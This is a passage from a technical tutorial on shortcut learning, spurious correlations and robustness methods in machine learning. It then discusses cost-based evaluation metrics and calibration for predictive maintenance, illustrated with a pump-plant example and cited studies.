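Suppose the engineer does get labels from a second plant, and the model performs well there. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether that success carries over to other shifts. It evaluates language models on several shifted test sets during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to a task.

Scores on two shifted tests can rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task in general. The study therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the part that ordinary accuracy explains. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between shifted tests A and B, and $r_{AI}$ and $r_{BI}$ are their correlations with the ordinary test, the partial correlation is

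$$r_{AB\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AI}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{AB} = 0.75$ and the other two correlations at 0.9, this comes to about −0.32. Among models with equal ordinary accuracy, those that do better on A therefore tend to do worse on B, even though scores on the two shifted tests are positively correlated across all models.

The study finds no general pattern. Whether two shifted tests had a positive or negative partial correlation depended strongly on the language model. For the pump plant, success on a rebuilt base is therefore weak evidence about how the model will perform in hot weather or with a new brand of sensor, and the engineer should test each expected change separately.

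## Finding and removing spurious correlations

An engineer needs to know which cues a model might be using before testing each expected change separately. Several diagnostic tests can help identify these cues, and the best-documented cases come from medicine and text.

### Testing at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

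The researchers suspected that the network was recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would give an AUROC of about 0.86 without any information about the lungs. The researchers trained networks to identify the hospital from an X-ray, and these were right more than 99.9% of the time.

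The drop at Indiana doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used this information, because Indiana's patients or labels might also have differed. To test this, the researchers resampled the training data. When both training institutions had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its own test set. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose at those institutions but not at Indiana.

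A test at another site can also miss a shortcut if that site has the same correlation.

### Attribution maps and altered images

An attribution map estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used these maps on networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 almost perfectly. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other sources. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the text markers that radiographers use to label left and right.

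The researchers also trained a generative network to turn an X-ray from an uninfected patient into one that looked like an infected patient's, and the reverse. These counterfactual images differed from the originals partly in the text markers and borders. Such a generator learns what distinguishes the two sets of images, which may not be what the classifier uses. To check, one has to give the classifier the altered image and see whether its prediction changes.

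A map can locate a cue without identifying it. If the lungs light up, the network may be responding to disease or to the texture that one scanner leaves on every image. Averaging maps over a dataset can also hide a cue that appears in different places in different images, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out. They keep a separate map for each image and compare three networks:

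- the network under audit;
- a network trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex;
- a reference network trained for the original task on data roughly balanced by that attribute.

They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by attribution, which gives the vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ for the three networks in that order. A linear fit then removes whatever $w$ explains from both $u$ and $v$. The shortcut score is the correlation between what is left:

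$$\rho_{shortcut} = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w}).$$

A high score means that the audited network and the attribute network share a spatial pattern that can't be explained by the reference network. An auditor can then group images with similar patterns and inspect each group separately. The method needs labels for a suspected attribute, so it can't discover a cue that nobody has thought of. An auditor also has to interpret marked squares carefully, because the score rises whether the two networks both rank a square unexpectedly high or both rank it unexpectedly low.

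### Training on the suspected cue alone

If a model can predict the label from a cue that should be irrelevant, the dataset allows a shortcut. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) tested for this in a popular collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. The genuine articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma scored classifiers by $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of articles classified as fake that are fake) and $R$ is recall (the share of fake articles that are classified as fake). A classifier given only the "subject" field reached an $F_1$ of 1.000, because no subject label appeared in both classes.

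This shows that the cue is enough to predict the label, but not that other models use it. A classifier given only the article text, for example, can't use the subject field. The articles contained two other obvious leaks: 99.2% of the genuine ones named Reuters, and 19.4% of the test articles had exact copies in the training set. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered $F_1$ only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. $F_1$ was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. The remaining signal was probably the publishers' house style, which is spread over too many words to delete.

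A poor score on a single cue doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since two cues can be useless separately and informative together.

Verma next trained on some topics and tested on others. The comparison included DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12% in the new topics. This drop alone lowers $F_1$, so the last column corrects for it.

| Model | Random split | Validation, training topics | Test, new topics | Test, new topics, share of fakes matched |
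|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.943 |
| DistilBERT | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.259 | 0.689 |

Anyone choosing a model by the random split or the validation score would have picked DistilBERT, which did far worse on new topics, with an average $F_1$ of 0.26 over five random seeds. Splitting by date barely revealed this weakness, probably because the publishers' styles hardly changed during the period.

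Verma also tried the models on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". Some of this failure may come from the change in length, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles average 415. That makes the result hard to interpret, although Verma treats this as the decisive test.

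### Reweighting groups

Once an engineer has found a shortcut, the simplest response is to give more weight in training to the examples where it fails. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset in which a bird's background correlates with its type. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

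Those 56 images carry only 1.2% of the weight in the average training loss, so a network can fit them poorly and still have a low average loss. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by $N/(4n_g)$, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. Each waterbird on land then has a weight of 21.4 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.34, and training minimises the unweighted average of the four groups' mean losses. Oversampling, which repeats the rare images, has a similar effect.

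In the two-cue pump example, this weighting makes the load cue agree with the label half the time. The load cue's weight in the log-odds falls from 2.94 to zero, so the best rule uses only vibration. Accuracy on the original plant's data drops from 95% to 80%.

Reweighting requires a group label for every training example. It can fail if the network memorises the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set instead of learning what a waterbird looks like, and it cannot help a group with no training examples.

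In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared oversampling with more elaborate methods on the task of detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time, and tested on images where this correlation was absent or reversed. One alternative, adversarial training, penalises features from which a second classifier can predict sex. Another reserves some features for the diagnosis and others for sex, and penalises the distance correlation (a measure of statistical dependence) between the two sets.

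| Training method | AUROC, no correlation | AUROC, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Oversampling and distance-correlation penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement here came from oversampling. Müller and Berens conclude that combining it with the penalty is the most reliable approach, but on these X-rays the combination gained one point, while scores varied by four or five points between training runs. The evidence for the combination is stronger on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern. When the correlation was reversed, AUROC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with oversampling and 0.98 with the combination.

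Adding the penalty to oversampling also left less information about the patient's sex in the network's diagnostic features. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from those features 54% of the time, compared with 67% after oversampling alone. All of these methods need a label for the confounding attribute on every training image.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

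$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[L(f_\theta(x), y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

In the pump example, the load rule gets every case wrong where load disagrees with the label, and no others, so its worst-group error is 100%. The vibration rule has a 20% error rate in every group, so group DRO selects it.

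Group DRO works well on Waterbirds when the group labels are available. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for group DRO, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. Average accuracy is lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 97.3%, because the background helps with most of the images.

Group DRO has trouble with networks large enough to fit every training example, because all the group losses approach zero and minimising the largest one no longer favours one solution over another. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to combine it with strong regularisation or early stopping. Wrong labels cause a different problem. If one pump site has the most mistaken work orders, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns, and training will concentrate on that site's mistakes.

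### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) suspected that ordinary networks often learn the core features but give them too little weight. They kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this gave 94.2% average accuracy and 92.9% worst-group accuracy.

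The new layer is an ordinary logistic regression, so it trains quickly, and only the small balanced set needs group labels. The method fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature. This could happen with a vibration network that reached zero training loss by recognising individual bearings.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Just Train Twice is designed to find exceptions to a spurious correlation automatically. It trains one network, duplicates the training examples that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on the enlarged set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues report 93.3% average and 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. However, they chose the method's settings using a validation set with group labels.

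Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, removed that help and selected every model by its accuracy on ordinary validation data, balanced only between classes. They also trained all the networks without the usual pretraining on other photographs.

| Method on Waterbirds, no group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 32.2% |
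| Just Train Twice | 88.1% | 32.9% |
| Balancing the classes only | 90.8% | 31.6% |
| Generative classifier | 96.8% | 79.4% |

Just Train Twice now gained less than one point over ordinary training. The lack of pretraining or the lack of group labels could explain the small gain, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues treat the method in the class-balanced row as a version of last-layer retraining for data without group labels, and it didn't help the worst group either.

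The generative classifier in the last row works differently. An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how likely the input would be under each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise. They add noise to a photograph of a bird, have the model remove it once given the label "landbird" and once given the label "waterbird", and choose the label with the smaller average error.

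Gradient starvation, in which learning slows once an easy feature fits most examples, should affect a generative model less because the model has to describe the bird in a photo as well as the background. Li and colleagues tested this on online comments. The gradient from majority examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier, but stayed about the same size in the generative one, growing slightly.

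The method needs no group labels, but it depends on the core feature varying little within each class. Suppose the core feature averages $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights independent features by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance, so the core feature gets a weight of $2/\sigma^2$ and the spurious one gets $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the core weight is 89, and the classifier labels nearly every example correctly even when the spurious feature disagrees with the label. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the core weight is 5.6, and accuracy on the examples where the two disagree falls to about 63%, although the core feature alone would give 95%. In a simulation by Li and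 colleagues, raising $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.6 made the generative classifier worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

For the same reason, a generative classifier would not help in the two-cue plant. It would learn how often each cue agrees with the label, combine those rates by Bayes' rule, and produce the same formula that follows the load cue.

The generative classifier had the highest worst-group or shifted accuracy on all five benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. On CelebA it led class balancing by only half a point, 69.4% to 68.9%. On online comments it led by 3.3 points, but its average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 90.1%. It also needs many passes through a large network to classify one image, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call "impractically high". A plant that can label even a small balanced set should probably try retraining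 the last layer first.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes an engineer knows which site each recording came from but not which cue is spurious. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in a paper of the same name, uses the differences between sites, called environments. It looks for features $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment:

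$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. Because this is hard to solve exactly, the practical version adds a penalty that grows when a small change to $w$ would reduce the loss in any one environment.

Suppose the load cue agrees with the label 95% of the time at one pump site and 90% at another. The best weight on load is 2.94 at the first site and 2.20 at the second, so load breaks the constraint. Vibration agrees 80% of the time at both sites, so its best weight is 1.39 at both and it satisfies the constraint. If load agreed 95% of the time at both sites, the constraint would not rule it out. Waterbirds was published as a single collection, so using the method on it would first require a second collection with a different share of matching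 backgrounds.

The penalty can also become useless in a large network. Once the network fits every training example, changing $w$ cannot reduce the loss anywhere, whichever features the network uses.

### Special methods against ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cast doubt on much of this research with a large comparison of methods. It introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They gave each method the same network designs and the same number of random searches over its settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total. Both had helped develop invariant risk minimisation, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

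Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best of the nine methods, which matches the averages and covariances of features across domains, reached 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning.

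The results depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. In one dataset of coloured digits, colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain, and the correlation reverses in one of them. With settings chosen using validation data from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With limited access to the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could find a better solution, but the usual validation on training domains didn't identify it.

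The DomainBed result is consistent with group DRO's success on Waterbirds because the two used different kinds of groups. In DomainBed, each group was a whole domain. On Waterbirds, each group was a combination of bird type and background, which identified the background as the feature to ignore. Shortcuts may also still predict the label in many of the domains, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue.

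Newer methods do somewhat better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports results on four of the DomainBed datasets (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 59.8% |
| Best special method with this network | ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
| Ordinary training | DeiT-S, a small vision transformer | 61.9% |
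| Best earlier mixture of experts | DeiT-S | 64.2% |
| Their own method | DeiT-S | 66.2% |

The newer network with ordinary training had the same average accuracy as the old network with the best special method. But accuracy on wildlife camera images fell from 47.2% to 42.0% with the switch to the newer network.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that forcing features to match across all domains discards information that is useful in only some domains. Their network contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and matches features only between domains that use the same expert. On the one dataset where they tested the parts of the method separately, ordinary training scored 86.2%, adding experts without matching raised this to 89.1%, and the full method reached 90.9%, so more than half of the gain came from the network's design. Matching features across every domain lowered accuracy to 87.1%.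 Training the full method took about 12 times as long as ordinary training of a ResNet-50, and no independent group has yet confirmed its lead.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Nobody can list all the spurious correlations in the training data of large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for them by starting from a model's errors. They collected 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and, after it, human reviewers to find errors that a misleading cue could explain. For instance, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining on a sunny day. For each remaining question, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, and kept the question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points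 or more.

This left 124 spurious correlations. On the original images, all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 41% expected from random guessing, partly because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The generated images are fairer evidence. On those with the misleading cue, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current models.

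Asking GPT-4o to watch for misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a larger effect. The researchers tested these two models on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | New misleading images, Llama / Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 35.2% | 73.4% / 81.2% |
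| Original images with misleading cues | 59.2% / 45.6% | 66.5% / 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 80.0% / 78.4% | 56.8% / 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2% / 64.8% | 64.7% / 74.5% |

After fine-tuning on the generated images, both models did much better on unfamiliar misleading cues but lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to look at the whole scene, and that their earlier performance had depended partly on shortcuts. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer that the cue suggests is wrong in every misleading image. This would help on new misleading images but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions reduced the drop, as expected under either explanation.

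### A procedure for a vibration model

For a model that diagnoses bearings from vibration, the engineer can start with four cues.

| Suspected cue | How it could come to match the label | How to break the match in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The plant fitted new sensors to its worst pumps | Hold out all recordings from some sensors |
| Site | One site sent in only its failed pumps | Hold out a whole site |
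| Load | Worn pumps happened to run at heavy load | Record healthy pumps at heavy load and faulty ones at light load |
| Recording session | The laboratory recorded all the faulty bearings in one week | Record healthy and faulty bearings in the same session |

The engineer first counts the healthy and faulty bearings for each value of each cue, then trains a small classifier on the four cues alone. A high score means a shortcut is available. The engineer also trains a second classifier to predict the sensor or the session from the vibration signal, which shows whether the main model could detect that cue.

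The engineer then tests the main model with each match between cue and label broken, keeping all recordings from a given bearing in either the training set or the test set. The engineer should report accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue, and use the number of bearings, not recordings, as the sample size. With 20 bearings that are exceptions to the match and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a five-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

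If accuracy drops, attribution can help to find the reason, because physics predicts where a bearing fault should appear. With the outer ring fixed and the balls pressing straight outwards, a defect on that ring causes impacts at the frequency

$$f_{outer} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the shaft's rotation frequency, $d$ the diameter of a ball and $D$ the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. For 9 balls, a shaft turning 25 times a second and $d/D = 0.2$, this is 90 Hz. A model that has learned the fault should respond to 90 Hz and its multiples in the envelope spectrum. If it responds mostly to 50 Hz, the frequency of the mains supply in many countries, it may be detecting electrical interference. The engineer can check by filtering out the 50 Hz component, or by adding it to healthy recordings, and seeing whether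 the diagnosis changes.

When the cue is known and every group has examples, it is sensible to try oversampling first, then retraining the last layer on a balanced set. The engineer should choose between the models by their worst-group accuracy on bearings not used in training, and keep other bearings for the final test.

Group labels are often missing, but the plant can recover many of them from its records. File timestamps identify the session, serial numbers identify the sensor, and motor current is a good guide to the load. If the records are missing, labelling a few hundred recordings by hand is probably a better use of time than an automatic method. Just Train Twice repeats the examples that the first model gets wrong, and at a plant with messy work orders, many of those examples have wrong labels. If 5% of the recordings are genuine exceptions to the shortcut and another 5% have wrong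 labels, about half of the repeated examples will be mislabelled. A search such as OODSelect can suggest where to look, but it needs labelled data from changed conditions and a large collection of trained models.

No training method can help if the cue matches the label perfectly. If the laboratory recorded every faulty bearing in one session and every healthy one in another, there are no exceptions to reweight, and a model that recognises the session fits the data as well as one that recognises the fault. The laboratory then has to remount some of the healthy and faulty bearings and record them in the same session.

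## Metrics that price errors wrongly

A model that relies on core features and passes a test on new bearings can still be the wrong one to deploy if the engineer chose it using a metric that gives the wrong weights to missed failures and false alarms.

### Ten thousand machine-weeks

Suppose a plant has records of 10,000 machine-weeks, each covering one machine for one week, and 330 of them ended in a failure. A missed failure costs 50 units, a false alarm costs 1, and for now a correct alarm costs nothing. The table compares two models with two policies that need no model.

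| Policy | Missed failures | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 330 | 0 | 96.7% | 16,500 |
| Always raise an alarm | 0 | 9,670 | 3.3% | 9,670 |
| Cautious model (recall 60%, false-alarm rate 0.5%) | 132 | 48 | 98.2% | 6,650 |
| Eager model (recall 90%, false-alarm rate 10%) | 33 | 967 | 90.0% | 2,620 |

The eager model is less accurate than never raising an alarm, but it costs less than a sixth as much. Even inspecting every machine every week costs less than never raising an alarm. Switching to $F_1$ doesn't help, because the cautious model scores higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.37 for the eager one.

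Which model is better depends on the plant. If a missed failure costs $M$ times as much as a false alarm, the total cost of errors, measured in false alarms, is $132M + 48$ for the cautious model and $33M + 967$ for the eager one. The two are equal at $M \approx 9.3$, and the cautious model costs less when $M$ is lower, as it might be in a plant with a standby pump beside every working one.

### The cheapest cutoff

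Let $p$ be the probability that a machine will fail this week, $M$ the cost of a missed failure and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of $pM$, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. The alarm is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%.$$

So the crew should inspect a machine even if it is 97% likely to be healthy. The 50% cutoff that many software packages use by default would be right only if the two errors cost the same.

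This derivation assumes that correct alarms are free and that the probabilities are accurate. The first assumption is easy to relax. If a correct alarm leads to a planned repair that costs $T$, the cutoff becomes

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M - T}.$$

With $T = 10$, the cutoff rises only from 1/51 to 1/41. With $T = 45$, it rises to 1/6, because a planned repair then costs almost as much as a breakdown and a warning saves little.

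Crew time can matter more. The eager model raises 1,264 alarms in 10,000 machine-weeks, or about five a week in a plant with forty pumps. Suppose the crew can inspect only two pumps a week, or 500 over the whole period. If it picks alarms at random, it catches about 118 failures and the total cost is about 11,000. The cautious model raises 246 alarms, so the crew can usually handle all of them and the cost stays at 6,650, now the lower of the two.

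If the eager model gives a probability as well as an alarm, the crew would do better to inspect the riskiest pumps first. The cutoff is then the higher of 1/51 and the probability for the last pump the crew has time to inspect. If some inspections take longer than others, the planner can rank pumps by expected saving per hour, $[\,p(M-T) - (1-p)F\,]/h$, where $h$ is the length of the job. The most useful offline metric for this crew is the number of failures among the two pumps the model ranks highest each week.

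### Where AUROC and cost disagree

AUROC averages over every cutoff, but the plant uses only one. With $P$ failures and $N$ healthy machine-weeks, a recall of $r$ and a false-alarm rate of $a$, the cost is

$$C = MP(1 - r) + FNa.$$

Lowering the cutoff raises both the recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $a$. This reduces the plant's costs as long as each extra point of false-alarm rate brings more than $FN/(MP)$ points of recall, which is $9{,}670/16{,}500 \approx 0.59$ in the example. The best cutoff is therefore where the slope of the curve of recall against false-alarm rate falls to 0.59. The rest of the curve affects the AUROC but not the plant's costs.

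If the cautious and eager models each give only two scores, high and low, their AUROCs are $(1 + r - a)/2$, or 0.80 and 0.90. The eager model has the higher AUROC whatever a breakdown costs. It is the right choice at $M = 50$, but at $M = 5$ it costs 1,132 and the cautious model costs 708, so an engineer who went by AUROC would choose the more expensive model.

### A week of service calls

Spiegel and colleagues at IBM measured how much the choice of metric can matter. They used data from 15,924 real devices, with prices they describe as "realistic but artificial". Each failure without a warning costs \$99: \$32 to process the ticket, \$51 for service and \$16 for eight hours of downtime. A correct alarm saves \$44 by avoiding the ticket and the six hours of downtime while a technician travels. A false alarm costs \$55 because it sends a technician to a healthy device.

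An alarm is worth raising when $44p > 55(1-p)$, so the cutoff should be 5/9, or about 56%. False alarms are the worse error here, unlike in the machine-weeks example.

The researchers tuned a random forest on the earlier weeks of data, once to maximise $F_1$ and once to maximise savings, and tested each version on a later week. The two versions had similar settings except for the cutoff, which was 0.36 for $F_1$ and 0.62 for savings. The version tuned for $F_1$ cost \$107,404 more than having no model. The version tuned for savings saved \$21,483, about 4% of the week's maintenance bill. Both cutoffs lie on the same curve of recall against false-alarm rate, so choosing between them does not change AUROC.

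To break even, the forest needed a recall more than 2.4 times its false-alarm rate. With the cutoff tuned for $F_1$, it did better than chance, but the ratio was well below 2.4.

The formula for $F_1$ shows why maximising it led to too many alarms. $F_1$ equals $2TP/(TP + FP + P)$, where $TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $P$ the number of devices that fail. One more alarm, on a device with failure probability $p$, adds an average of $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises $F_1$ only if $p$ is more than half the current $F_1$. Since $F_1$ can't exceed 1, the cutoff that maximises it is never above 50%, however serious a false alarm is compared with a missed failure. In the machine-weeks example, the same rule leads to too few alarms, because half of any reasonably good $F_1$ is far above the best cutoff of 1/51.

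Spiegel and colleagues repeated the comparison for nine combinations of lead time and prediction window, adding a cost for replacing parts too early. In all nine, maintenance cost 6% to 35% more than with no model when they tuned for $F_1$, and 1% to 8% less when they tuned for savings. These figures are still calculated from stored records, and they assume that a technician who responds to a correct alarm prevents the failure.

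### Calibration

The rule $p > 1/51$ works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 2% of the machines given a 2% risk fail. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration. If an engineer halves every probability, the order of the machines and the AUROC stay the same, but the 1/51 cutoff misses machines with a true risk of 3%.

SMOTE, a common treatment for rare failures, also damages calibration. It adds artificial failure cases until failures are as common as non-failures. In *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance*, Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas (2026) trained a small neural network with and without SMOTE on AI4I 2020, a set of 10,000 synthetic machine records in which about 3.4% are failures.

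| | Without SMOTE | With SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (area under the curve of precision against recall) | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Calibration error | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities) | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The researchers computed calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed failure rates, weighted by bin size. The network ranked machines about equally well with and without SMOTE, but its calibration error was more than ten times higher with SMOTE.

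An error of this kind follows from Bayes' rule. In the machine-weeks example there are 29 healthy cases for every failure, so making the classes equal multiplies the odds of failure by about 29. A machine with a true risk of 2% then gets a predicted risk of about 37%. An engineer who applied the 1/51 cutoff to these predictions would raise an alarm at a true risk of 0.07% and inspect almost everything. Dividing the predicted odds by 29 before applying the cutoff would roughly correct this. The correction isn't exact because SMOTE doesn't copy the real failures exactly.

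The engineer can also search for a good cutoff on validation data instead of deriving one from theory. Dale Luche and colleagues lowered the cutoff for the SMOTE network to 0.044, which caught 306 of 339 failures and raised 1,196 false alarms. They present this as a warning about the false alarms that come with high recall. But if a missed failure counts as much as 50 false alarms, the total penalty is about 2,850, compared with 16,950 for never raising an alarm.

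They recommend a random forest for plants that act on predicted probabilities, because its curve looked closest to the ideal in a plot of the pooled predictions. But averaged across their ten test folds, the network without SMOTE had a lower calibration error (0.010) than the forest (0.058). The ranking of the two model types also depended on the metric, with the forest slightly ahead on AUROC and the network on average precision, though both differences were smaller than the variation between folds.

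Calibration can fail after deployment too. Suppose failures fall from 3.3% to 1% of machine-weeks while failing machines look the same as before. The odds of failure should then be multiplied by

$$\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.033/0.967} \approx 0.30,$$

so a predicted risk of 5% should become 1.5%, which is below the cutoff. This correction needs only the new failure rate. It does not work when the relation between a cue and a failure has changed, as in the two-cue plant.

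### Forecasts of remaining life

Researchers usually score models that forecast a part's remaining useful life by squared error, which treats a forecast 50 cycles too long as equally bad as one 50 cycles too short. If a plant schedules replacements by the forecast, the long forecast can lead to a breakdown, while the short one wastes 50 cycles of a working part.

Researchers who use NASA's turbofan data, a set of simulated jet engines that run until they fail, often report an asymmetric score as well. Let $d$ be the predicted life minus the true life. Each engine adds

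$$s(d) = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (the forecast is too short)} \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \geq 0 \text{ (the forecast is too long)} \end{cases}$$

to the total, and lower totals are better. A forecast that is too long predicts the failure late, and one that is too short predicts it early.

| Size of error | Squared error | Score if early | Score if late |
|---|---|---|---|
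| 10 cycles | 100 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 50 cycles | 2,500 | 45.8 | 147.4 |
| 100 cycles | 10,000 | 2,190 | 22,025 |

For an error of 50 cycles, a late forecast has 3.2 times the penalty of an early one. This asymmetry can change which model ranks higher. A model that is always 18 cycles late has a lower squared error than one that is always 20 cycles early, but a higher asymmetric penalty (5.0 against 3.7). A plant that replaces each part on its forecast date would also prefer the early model, because with the late one every part would break before it was replaced.

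However, the constants 10 and 13 are not costs, and the score misrepresents the cost of some errors. A breakdown costs about the same whether the forecast was 50 or 100 cycles late, but the score penalizes the second error 149 times as much. One badly misjudged engine can therefore decide a comparison between two models. The score probably penalizes small late errors too little, since a forecast 10 cycles late can also cause a breakdown but is penalized only 1.5 times as much as one 10 cycles early. The cost rate that Kamariotis and colleagues compute avoids both problems because it uses the cost of the replacement or breakdown that each forecast leads to.

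### A benchmark with stated costs

Benchmark organisers can publish the penalty for each error before anyone trains a model, as the truck maker Scania did in its industrial challenge for a real fleet. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which combine operating records, repair records and truck specifications for one anonymised engine component. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) reports that the fleet has 33,641 trucks and the operating records have 107 features. Many of these features are counters that only increase, so *SurvCF(t)* (2026) converts them into changes between consecutive readings.

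Competitors had to put each truck in one of five classes, from "no failure soon" to "failure imminent". The penalty for a warning that came too early was 7 points if it was one class off, rising to 10 for calling a healthy truck an imminent failure. For a warning that came too late, the penalty was 200 points for one class, rising to 500 for calling an imminent failure healthy. The worst late warning was therefore penalized 50 times as heavily as the worst early one, the same ratio as in the machine-weeks example.

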